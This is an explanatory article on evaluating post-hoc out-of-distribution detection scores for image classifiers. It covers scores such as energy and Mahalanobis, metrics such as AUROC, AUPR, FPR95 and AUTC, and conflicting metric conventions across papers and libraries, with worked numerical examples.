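# How post-hoc out-of-distribution detection scores are evaluated

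## What is tested when a detection score is evaluated?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier was trained to recognise. A classifier assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will therefore label a photograph of an apple as a frog or a truck, sometimes with a confidence close to 100%. Researchers call inputs from the training classes in-distribution (ID) and all others out-of-distribution (OOD), or outliers. The distinction depends on what an image depicts, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID if dogs are one of the training classes.

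A system that can recognise an outlier can switch to a cautious fallback policy or refer the case to a person instead of guessing. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) mentions both options and gives self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as the applications where this matters most.

A post-hoc detection score is a number that anyone with access to a trained classifier can compute for an input without changing the network's weights. Other methods change the training, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods mainly by this difference. Inventing and comparing post-hoc scores takes little effort, since many of them can run on the same downloaded network. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared twenty of them.

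Detecting OOD inputs is different from detecting misclassified ones. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs mistakes a dog for a cat, the dog is still in-distribution, so a perfect OOD detector would accept it. Lu and colleagues therefore treat misclassification detection as a separate task.

### Features, logits and softmax

An image classifier passes pixels through successive layers to produce a list of numbers called features. Most detection research uses the features from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this layer has 2,048 features. For each class, the output layer multiplies the features by learned weights, sums the results and adds a constant to produce a number called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing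 each result by their total. People usually read these numbers as probabilities.

A toy classifier has two features and three classes. Its weights are (1, 2) for cat, (1, −2) for dog and (1, −3) for horse, and its constants are zero. An image with features (4, 1) gets a cat logit of 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. The table lists the logits for this image and for a second one with features (1, 1). Its last column is the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits.

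| | Features | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (4, 1) | 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 6 | 6.02 |
| Image B | (1, 1) | 3, −1, −2 | 0.976 | 3 | 3.02 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 3 from all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, and both images get the same probability of being a cat. The largest logit and the energy score do change. The features also differ between the two images. If the training photographs of cats cluster around (4, 1), image B lies three units away from them.

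Something similar happens with real networks. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows one ID image and one outlier with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The toy example oversimplifies in one respect, though. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), ID and OOD inputs often have similar average logits but differ in shape, with a lower peak and higher remaining logits for the outliers.

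### From a score to a decision

A score becomes a detector when it is given a threshold. If an input's score reaches the threshold, the detector accepts the input and the system keeps the classifier's label. Otherwise, the detector flags the input as OOD and the system abstains. A higher score usually means "more likely ID". Some papers define their scores the other way round, and negating those scores makes them follow the same convention.

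Practitioners usually set the threshold from ID data alone, because they don't know in advance which outliers a system will meet. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) describes the typical choice, a threshold that accepts about 95% of ID inputs. With 10,000 held-out ID images, it sits just above the 500 lowest scores, so choosing it means wrongly rejecting those 500 images. The main purpose of the standard test is to measure how many outliers this threshold accepts.

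### The standard test

A few datasets recur throughout this literature. CIFAR-10 consists of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits and is used mostly as a source of outliers and occasionally as the ID dataset. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and many of the classes closely resemble one another.

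*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual experiment in a few steps. Suppose CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset and SVHN is the out-of-distribution dataset. The experimenter trains a network on the CIFAR-10 training images, or downloads a trained one, and freezes its weights. This network is called the backbone. The experimenter then runs the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through it and records a score for each. Training images would make the detector look better than it is, because a network tends to be more confident about images it has already fitted.

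The SVHN images, which serve as the outliers, then go through the same network and formula, after resizing if their dimensions differ. In the basic version of the test, an image counts as OOD because of the dataset it comes from, and nobody judges the images individually.

The remaining step is to measure how well the two lists of scores separate, which depends only on the order of the scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, point out that applying any strictly increasing function to a score leaves its evaluation unchanged. A score of 0.9 therefore need not mean a 90% chance of anything, and the evaluation of a probability can be fairly compared with that of an energy score, which has no upper limit.

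Liu and colleagues compared the largest softmax probability with the energy score on a Wide ResNet, a common image network, using CIFAR-10 as in-distribution (ID) data and SVHN as outliers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the softmax score accepted 48.49% of SVHN images and the energy score accepted 35.59%. This error rate is called the FPR95, and energy did better on it. Softmax did better on the AUROC, the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier, with 91.89% against 90.96% for energy on the same network and images.

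Researchers normally repeat the evaluation with several outlier datasets and report the average alongside the individual results. Each individual result applies to one combination of backbone, dataset pair, score and metric, all of which the experimenter chooses.

### The scores, by what they read

The simplest scores use only the classifier's outputs. The baseline in Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, is maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest probability softmax produces. The maximum logit skips the softmax step. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it for datasets like ImageNet-1K, where a classifier may give a familiar image a low MSP because it splits its probability between several similar-looking classes. Energy combines all the logits, as shown in the table above. ODIN, from Liang,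 Li and Srikant (2017), *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, adds two steps to MSP. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, then divides the resulting logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. The shift tends to raise the top probability more for ID images than for outliers.

A second group reads the features:

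- The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, is minus the distance from an input's features *h* to the nearest class average *μ*. The distance is (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*), where Σ is the covariance of the training features around their class averages, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the training data already vary a lot.
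- The relative Mahalanobis score of Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, first subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, which cancels directions that say little about class.
- The nearest-neighbour score (KNN), from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), scales each feature vector to length one and takes minus the distance to the *k*-th closest training example.
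- ViM, from Wang and colleagues, draws on logits as well. It measures how far the features stray from the main directions of variation in the training set, and up to a change of scale it equals the energy score minus a multiple of that distance.

One score name can cover more than one procedure. Lee and colleagues tested the plain Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a ResNet and got an AUROC of 93.92%. Slightly changing the input pixels and combining several layers of the network raised it to 99.14%. Zhang and colleagues list the plain and multi-layer versions as separate methods. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) rank Mahalanobis methods among the most effective at ImageNet scale but found that performance varied widely between networks. They reduced this variation by scaling the features to a common length.

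ReAct and ASH alter the activations, which are the individual feature values, and then usually compute an energy score from the result. ReAct (Sun et al.) caps every activation, typically at the 90th percentile of activations on ID data. Sun et al. reason that outliers tend to produce a few abnormally large activations, which inflate the logits. For each input, ASH (Djurisic et al.) sets most activations in a late layer to zero and scales up or flattens the rest. One of its best ImageNet settings zeroes 90% of them.

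GradNorm (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021, *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*) starts from the gap between the softmax output and a uniform distribution, in which all classes are equally likely. The score is the size of that gap's gradient, which describes how the gap changes as the network's weights change. The score tends to be larger for ID inputs.

All of these scores are post-hoc because the network's weights stay fixed. MSP uses only the network's ordinary output, while Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM also require the training images, or at least statistics of their features.

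### Where the protocol came from

Hendrycks and Gimpel defined the task in a 2017 conference paper. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with a practical shortcut, using existing public datasets as outliers. Earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested CIFAR classifiers on scene photographs and random noise, and a handwritten-digit classifier on letters from other alphabets. They also ran tests on text and speech, sometimes training on some of a dataset's topics and using the rest as outliers.

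The metrics were the AUROC and the AUPR, a related summary that depends on how common outliers are in the test. With MSP as the score, CIFAR-10 against scene photographs gave an AUROC of 95%, and CIFAR-100 gave 91%. The digit classifier gave random noise an absurdly high average confidence of 91%, yet the AUROC was still 90% because real digits usually scored even higher. This is why researchers could build on softmax confidence even though they distrusted it. The paper describes the ID side inconsistently, in one place as the correctly classified test images and in another as all of them. Discarding the errors would make the task easier, since misclassified images tend to have low confidence.

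Liang and colleagues' 2018 conference paper on ODIN set the form of the test that later authors copied. They trained two network designs separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested every network against the same seven outlier sets, five of natural images and two of noise. They also added a metric to the earlier ones, the false positive rate, which is the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. In their headline result, ODIN cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10 against cropped images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

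That comparison favoured ODIN because MSP has nothing to tune, while Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and nudge size separately for each outlier dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that dataset. Lee and colleagues objected that such knowledge of the outliers is often impossible to get beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues later listed this tuning among the field's erroneous practices. Liang and colleagues did report that it seemed unimportant which outliers were used for tuning. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning ReAct on images of pure noise.

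Later papers kept the rest of the design with few changes. Three of the six outlier sets that Liu and colleagues used with CIFAR in 2020 come from the ODIN paper, and both Sun and colleagues and Djurisic and colleagues kept all six. For ImageNet-1K, Djurisic and colleagues used the ReAct set-up unchanged, including its four outlier datasets, and copied most of the baseline figures from the ReAct paper without rerunning them. *TriScore* (October 2026) still starts from a frozen classifier. It computes energy after subtracting each class's average logit on ID data and combines the result with other signals.

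## What do AUROC, AUPR and the false positive rate at 95% recall measure?

A detector can mistakenly flag an ID input or accept an outlier. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector treats correctly, combines these two mistakes in proportions that depend on how common outliers are. If outliers make up 1% of the inputs, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose the AUROC and the AUPR instead of accuracy for this reason. Unlike the false positive rate at 95% recall, these two metrics don't depend on any single threshold.

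### Four outcomes at one threshold

All three metrics come from binary classification, where one class carries the name "positive" and the other "negative". The names are only labels, and either class can be the positive one. Suppose for now that it is ID. An ID input that the detector accepts is then a true positive (TP), and one that it flags is a false negative (FN). An outlier that it accepts is a false positive (FP), and one that it flags is a true negative (TN). Three ratios follow:

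- True positive rate, or recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of outliers that it accepts.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of accepted inputs that really are ID.

In an invented example that makes these metrics easy to calculate, ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance 1, and OOD scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. Real scores rarely follow normal distributions (a softmax probability can't exceed 1, for instance). Fixing the OOD mean at 0 and the ID variance at 1 doesn't affect the metrics, because any two normal distributions can be shifted and rescaled to this form without changing the order of the scores.

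We compare two detectors. The equal-spread detector has *m* = 2 and *s* = 1, so its ID and OOD scores vary equally. The wide-outlier detector has *m* = 3.16 and *s* = 2. Its OOD scores are further below the ID scores on average but vary twice as much, so some are extremely low while others overlap with the ID scores.

Suppose the equal-spread detector receives 10,000 inputs, half of them outliers, and its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. That threshold is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, because 5% of a standard normal distribution lies below −1.645.

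| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Outliers | 1,806 | 3,194 | 5,000 |

With ID as the positive class, recall is 95%, the false positive rate is 1,806 / 5,000 = 36% and precision is 4,750 / 6,556 = 72%. If OOD is the positive class instead, the same detector, threshold and data give different values. Recall is then the share of outliers flagged (64%), the false positive rate is the share of ID inputs flagged (5%), and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers (93%).

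### AUROC is a ranking probability

Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest raises both the true and false positive rates from 0 to 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUROC is the area under this curve.

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counted as half. Each time the falling threshold passes an outlier, the false positive rate rises by one step and the curve moves to the right. The curve's height at that step is the share of ID inputs that score above the outlier. With the equal-spread detector, an outlier that scores 0 adds a strip of height 98%, and an outlier that scores 2 adds a strip of height 50%. Adding up the strips gives the average height over all outliers, which is the probability that a random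 ID input outscores a random outlier.

For the normal example, this probability has a formula. The difference between a random ID score and a random OOD score is itself normal, with mean *m* and variance 1 + *s*². The ID input wins whenever the difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(*m* / √(1 + *s*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The equal-spread detector gets Φ(2 / √2) = Φ(1.41) and the wide-outlier detector gets Φ(3.16 / √5) = Φ(1.41). Both have an AUROC of 92.1%.

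Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC doesn't change if outliers are treated as the positive class and the scores are negated, because the probability that *S* exceeds *E* equals the probability that −*E* exceeds −*S*. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Values below 50% mean that outliers usually score higher than ID inputs. For example, on a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 38.22% over three outlier sets for RankFeat, a score that simplifies the network's feature matrices.

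Zhang and colleagues also describe AUROC as the probability that the detector correctly separates ID and OOD samples. That description fits a comparison between two inputs, one of each kind. In use, a detector compares a single input's score with a threshold, which is harder. When half the inputs are outliers, the best threshold for the equal-spread detector is 1, halfway between the means, and it classifies only 84% of inputs correctly. Both invented detectors have an AUROC above 90%, which Hendrycks and Gimpel rate as "excellent" in a footnote. They rate 80% to 90% as "good", but call the scale debatable and imprecise.

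### The two forms of FPR95

The standard test uses the ID-positive version of FPR95. In the normal example, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is *m* − 1.645, and the share of outliers above it is Φ((1.645 − *m*) / *s*). That share is 36% for the equal-spread detector and 22% for the wide-outlier detector.

FPR95 (OOD positive) sets the threshold at 1.645*s*, so that 95% of outliers fall below it and are flagged. The metric is the share of ID inputs that also fall below the threshold, Φ(1.645*s* − *m*). The equal-spread detector again gets 36%, because its two score distributions are mirror images of each other. The wide-outlier detector gets 55%, because some of its outliers score high in the ID range and the threshold has to be high enough to flag them.

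The two detectors have the same AUROC, but each has the lower FPR95 under one of its two definitions. The wide-outlier detector is better if the priority is to avoid flagging ID inputs, and the equal-spread detector is better if nearly every outlier must be caught. Their ROC curves cross, and AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use in practice.

Real scores can differ even more. Liang and colleagues tested the MSP baseline on a DenseNet, another common image network, with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. The AUROC was nearly the same for cropped TinyImageNet images (83.0%) and images of uniform noise (83.2%). But at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the detector accepted 67.8% of the TinyImageNet images and 88.3% of the noise images. On a Wide ResNet, the AUROC for images of Gaussian noise was 84.3%, but the detector accepted 99.2% of them.

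As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose every noise image gets the same score and 16% of ID images score lower. A random ID image then scores higher than a random noise image 84% of the time. The threshold for FPR95 (ID positive) is set so that only 5% of ID images score lower, which puts it below the noise images' score. The detector therefore accepts every noise image, and FPR95 (ID positive) is 100%. Raising the threshold slightly, to just above the noise images' score, would flag all of them but also reject 16% of ID images, so FPR95 (OOD positive) would be about 16%.

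One point on the ROC curve doesn't determine the others, so a reader can't calculate one form of FPR95 from the other, even with the AUROC. The calculation requires the full curve or the two lists of scores.

### Detection error

Several early papers also report a "detection error". Liang and colleagues define it as

½ × (1 − true positive rate) + ½ × false positive rate,

taken at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. It is the chance of a wrong decision when ID inputs and outliers are equally common. The first term is always 2.5%, so the whole metric is 2.5% plus half of FPR95 (ID positive) and adds no information. ODIN's headline gain on CIFAR-10, for instance, corresponds to a fall in detection error from 19.9% to 4.7%.

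DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, also use the term "detection error", but for the lowest error that any threshold can achieve, again with both classes weighted equally. The equal-spread detector has a detection error of 20.6% by Liang and colleagues' definition and 15.9% by DeVries and Taylor's. For the wide-outlier detector, the figures are 13.7% and 13.5%. The gap varies by detector, so no constant correction would remove it. The minimum over thresholds is also a somewhat optimistic forecast, because finding the best threshold requires labelled outliers of the kind the system will receive.

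### AUPR and the share of outliers

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. This area is the average precision over all levels of recall. AUPR-In treats ID inputs as positive, so its precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID. AUPR-Out treats outliers as positive, so its precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers.

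Unlike the true and false positive rates, precision mixes the two classes. Let π be the share of outliers among all inputs, *r* the share of outliers that the detector flags and *f* the share of ID inputs that it flags. Then the share of flagged inputs that are outliers is

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

The rates *r* and *f* each use examples from only one class, so they don't change when outliers become rarer. The ROC curve is built from only these two rates, so AUROC doesn't depend on π. Precision does depend on π, so AUPR does too.

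At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, the equal-spread detector flags 64% of outliers (*r*) and 5% of ID inputs (*f*). If half of 10,000 inputs are outliers, it flags 3,444 inputs, and 3,194 of them (93%) are outliers. If 1% are outliers, it flags 64 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs. Only 11% of the flagged inputs are then outliers, with about eight false alarms for every outlier flagged.

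| Share of outliers | AUROC | AUPR-In | AUPR-Out | Flagged inputs that are outliers, at 95% ID acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| 10% | 92.1% | 99% | 67% | 59% |
| 1% | 92.1% | 99.9% | 27% | 11% |

A detector that assigns scores at random flags the same share of both classes, so its precision at every threshold, and therefore its AUPR, equals the share of the positive class. For the inputs in the table, this baseline is 99% for AUPR-In and 1% for AUPR-Out, so an AUPR-In of 99.9% is only slightly better than random, while an AUPR-Out of 27% is far better.

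Hendrycks and Gimpel print the random baseline next to every AUPR, and their results show why it's needed. Three of their dataset pairs have the same rounded AUROC of 95%. With CIFAR-10 against scene photographs, outliers make up 67% of the test set and AUPR-Out is 97%. With handwritten digits against black-and-white CIFAR-10 images, the share is 50% and AUPR-Out is 95%. With news stories on 40 subjects against stories on 12 held-out subjects, the share is only 7.2% and AUPR-Out is 60%. The shapes of the score distributions presumably differ too, so the share of outliers may not account for the whole drop. Ranking the three tasks by AUPR-Out would make the news task look by far the hardest, but ranking them by AUPR-In would make it look the easiest, at 100% against 95% for the digits and 89% for CIFAR-10.

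The two forms of AUPR can differ even when half the inputs are outliers. With that split, the wide-outlier detector gets 87% for AUPR-In and 94% for AUPR-Out. In Liang and colleagues' test of Gaussian noise on the Wide ResNet, which used similar numbers of ID and noise images, AUPR-In was higher, at 90.2% compared with 70.9% for AUPR-Out. The lowest scores in that test belonged mostly to unusual CIFAR-100 images, so flagging only the lowest-scoring images would have caught few outliers.

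### Which metric suits rare outliers?

Outliers are presumably uncommon in most applications, and researchers disagree about whether a metric should account for this. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that AUROC "is not ideal" when one class is far more common than the other, and they reported AUPR because it adjusts for the difference. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues consider it desirable that class imbalance doesn't affect AUROC, but they also report both forms of AUPR in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), which is about recognising boats and buoys from an autonomous vessel.

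The case for AUPR-Out is that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If outliers made up 1% of inputs, nearly nine in ten flags could be wrong even with an AUROC of 92.1%. AUPR-Out can also differ between detectors with the same AUROC. At a 1% outlier share, it is 27% for the equal-spread detector and 64% for the wide-outlier detector.

That difference comes from the lowest scores. When outliers are rare, precision is high only at thresholds that flag almost no ID inputs. At the threshold that flags one ID input in a thousand, the wide-outlier detector catches 51% of outliers and the equal-spread detector catches 14%. AUROC gives this region very little weight because flagging rates between 0 and 0.1% of ID inputs make up a thousandth of the range it averages over. FPR95 (ID positive) excludes this region because it uses only the threshold that flags one ID input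 in twenty.

The case against AUPR is that it adjusts for the share of outliers in the test set, which usually reflects only the sizes of the available datasets. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's own CIFAR tests, between 51% and 79% of the images were outliers. An AUPR-Out calculated from such a mixture doesn't show how well the detector would work if outliers were rare.

Dataset sizes also distort comparisons of AUPR between outlier sets. The ImageNet-1K benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has 45,000 ID test images, and its outlier sets include NINCO, with 5,879 images, and SSB-hard, with 49,000. If a detector's scores followed the equal-spread example on both, its AUROC would be 92.1% on each, but its AUPR-Out would be about 69% on NINCO and 93% on SSB-hard. NINCO would look much harder only because it is smaller. An average of the two AUPR values would be just as hard to interpret.

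AUPR-Out is therefore informative about rare outliers only when the test set contains them at a realistic rate or the results are reweighted to that rate, which requires no new images. Since *r* and *f* don't depend on the share of outliers, anyone with the ROC curve can put an assumed share into the precision formula and recalculate the result. A published AUROC isn't enough, because curves with the same area can give very different precision, as the two invented detectors show. The calculation also needs enough ID images, because with 10,000 of them, an *f* of one in a thousand amounts to only ten images.

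### Papers disagree about the positive class

AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, but FPR95 and AUPR depend on that choice, so papers that don't specify the positive class often report different quantities under the same name. Becktor and colleagues distinguish the two false positive rates with an ID or OOD subscript. According to their review, earlier work by Hendrycks's group treats outliers as positive, whereas Liu and colleagues' energy paper and several later methods treat ID inputs as positive. These papers cite one another but don't mention that they switch between the two calculations.

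Becktor and colleagues put ODIN in a third group, which reports the true negative rate at 95% recall. But the ODIN paper reports the false positive rate, with in-distribution data as the positive class. The error is harmless because the true negative rate is 100% minus the false positive rate.

The same metric can also have two names. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, treat ID as the positive class but set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of outliers. ID inputs that are wrongly flagged are then false negatives, so they call their metric FNR@95. They note that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) call the same metric FPR@95 because they treat outliers as the positive class. The ODIN paper also uses the name FPR@95, but for a different metric.

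The most consequential inconsistency is between two versions of OpenOOD, a benchmark meant to make results comparable. In the original *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat ID samples as positive and say that their AUPR is the one other papers call AUPR-In. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD samples as positive, citing general machine-learning practice and Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedents. Hendrycks and Gimpel are a weaker precedent than this suggests, because they reported AUPR with each class as positive in turn and called the ID examples positive in their image experiments.

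The table applies these conventions to the wide-outlier detector.

| Source | Positive class | What the threshold fixes at 95% | Name of the metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | ID | ID inputs accepted | FPR at 95% TPR | 22% |
| Tajwar and colleagues | ID | Outliers flagged | FNR@95 | 55% |
| Becktor and colleagues | Each in turn | ID inputs accepted, or outliers flagged | FPR95 with subscript ID or OOD | 22% or 55% |
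| Yang and colleagues (OpenOOD v1) | ID | ID inputs accepted | FPR@95 | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues (OpenOOD v1.5) | OOD | Outliers flagged | FPR@95 | 55% |

The entry for OpenOOD v1 involves a small inference because Yang and colleagues name the positive class when they define AUROC and AUPR, but not when they define FPR@95 in terms of true and false positive rates.

If their descriptions are accurate, the two versions of OpenOOD therefore publish FPR@95 and AUPR figures that can't be compared directly. This affects the full results of version 1, which list FPR@95, AUROC and AUPR for each method, and the online results table of version 1.5. The printed tables of version 1.5 use AUROC, so they aren't affected. The FPR95 figures in the 2019 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich also shouldn't be compared directly with those from the ODIN and energy papers. The same applies to comparing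 detection errors from Liang and colleagues with those from DeVries and Taylor, and to comparing AUPR values from tests with different shares of outliers.

Software may not follow the definition given in a paper. The convention depends on which class the evaluation code labels 1, and libraries also differ in this choice. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* labels outliers 1 and ID inputs 0. Another Python library, detectors, labels ID inputs 1 and outliers 0 when it calculates the false positive rate, but computes AUPR with both labelings. The same scores could therefore produce a different "FPR95" in each library, even if the user makes no mistake.

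The supplement to *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) writes the usual metric as FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD means inputs with a semantic shift, which depict something outside the known classes. This longer name removes the ambiguity because it specifies both which inputs the detector wrongly accepts and which inputs have their acceptance rate fixed at 95%.

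## What do these metrics miss about a system in use?

The standard test would differ from real use even if every paper defined its metrics the same way. It uses one set of outliers at a time and doesn't measure whether the classifier labels the accepted inputs correctly. Some critics go further and argue that scores taken from a classifier measure the wrong thing.

### One threshold for every outlier set

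A system in use has to apply one threshold to every input. Researchers compute the AUROC separately for each dataset pair, without fixing a threshold, so high values on several outlier sets don't guarantee that any single threshold works for all of them. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, show this with two detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN on a DenseNet and SNGP. SNGP isn't post-hoc, because it requires training a network with a special feature extractor and output layer.

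The threshold was fixed in two ways. One threshold flags 5% of CIFAR-10 test images. The other uses CIFAR-100 as practice outliers and is set where the share of CIFAR-10 images flagged equals the share of CIFAR-100 images missed. Each threshold stays the same for all three outlier sets, including LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

| | TinyImageNet | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN: AUROC | 99.1% | 97.9% | 89.9% |
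| ODIN: outliers missed, 5% of ID images flagged | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN: outliers missed, practice threshold (19.6% of ID images flagged) | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP: AUROC | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| SNGP: outliers missed, 5% of ID images flagged | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP: outliers missed, practice threshold (16.2% of ID images flagged) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

ODIN's AUROC is only about one point lower on LSUN than on TinyImageNet, but at the 5% threshold it misses more than twice as many outliers on LSUN. At the same threshold, it misses half of the SVHN outliers. The practice threshold reduces that share to 17% but flags one in five CIFAR-10 images.

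This objection is stronger against AUROC and FPR95 (OOD positive), whose threshold changes with each outlier set, than against FPR95 (ID positive). The shares missed at the 5% threshold are FPR95 (ID positive) values. That threshold depends only on ID data, so a paper that reports this metric for each outlier set has already tested a single threshold. Averages can also hide the problem, since ODIN's three results at the 5% threshold average 22%, but none of them is close to that.

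The gap between AUROC and performance at a fixed threshold also appears outside image data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, reports poor FPR95 for several detectors whose AUROC was still useful on some kinds of anomaly.

### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also want a metric for how much room a detector leaves for choosing the threshold. Two detectors that separate ID inputs from outliers perfectly both have an AUROC of 100%, even if the gap between the two groups of scores is wide for one detector and narrow for the other. A slightly misplaced threshold is more likely to cause errors when the gap is narrow.

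The proposed metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), requires scores between 0 and 1. At each threshold in that range, it averages the share of ID inputs flagged and the share of outliers accepted. The AUTC is the mean of these averages over all thresholds. A value of 0 is ideal, and a detector with no separation gets 0.5.

The calculation can be simplified. An outlier that scores 0.7 passes every threshold up to 0.7, so it contributes 0.7 to the area for accepted outliers. An ID input that scores 0.7 fails every threshold above 0.7, so it contributes 0.3 to the area for flagged ID inputs. Averaging over all inputs gives

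AUTC = ½ × (1 − mean ID score + mean OOD score).

The AUTC depends only on the distance between the two average scores, which can change without affecting any decision. If every ID input scores 0.6 and every outlier scores 0.5, the AUTC is 0.45. An increasing function that moves these scores to 0.95 and 0.05 lowers it to 0.05 without changing the order of the inputs. A threshold set just above the lowest 5% of ID scores would move with the scores, so the wider gap would bring no benefit. Energy and Mahalanobis scores must also be converted to the range from 0 to 1, and the choice of conversion affects the AUTC.

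Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and warn that the AUTC may also conflict with calibration. In a calibrated detector, for example, inputs with a score of 0.8 have an 80% chance of being ID. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, and 80% of the inputs in a group of similar images are ID. A calibrated detector gives every image in the group a score of 0.8, but raising those scores to 1 would improve the AUTC.

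The AUTC can favour the detector that makes more mistakes, as it does on TinyImageNet. SNGP has the better AUTC there, 0.26 against 0.34 for ODIN, but misses three times as many outliers when both flag 5% of CIFAR-10 images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether a wider separation makes detection more robust. They recommend reporting error rates at a single threshold alongside the AUTC, and choosing that threshold without using the outliers from the final test, which is useful advice even without the AUTC.

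### Mistakes on known classes

The AUROC, FPR95 and AUTC all ignore whether the classifier labels ID inputs correctly. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, notes this about the AUTC. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears.

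Suppose this classifier receives eight photographs of apes and bears, and two outliers, a meerkat and a house number. It labels six of the eight correctly. Score A ranks those six highest, then the two mislabelled photographs, then the outliers. Score B also ranks the six highest but puts the outliers above the mislabelled photographs. Score A has an AUROC of 100%, while score B has 75% because it misorders four of the 16 pairings of a photograph with an outlier.

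A user who wants to avoid wrong labels has no reason to prefer score A. The classifier can't label an outlier correctly, so accepting the meerkat does as much harm as accepting a mislabelled bear. Both scores lead to the same number of errors however many inputs the system accepts:

| Inputs accepted | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among them | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Error rate among accepted inputs | 0% | 14% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

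Risk-coverage evaluation measures these errors directly. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. In this example, the AURC is 11% for both scores.

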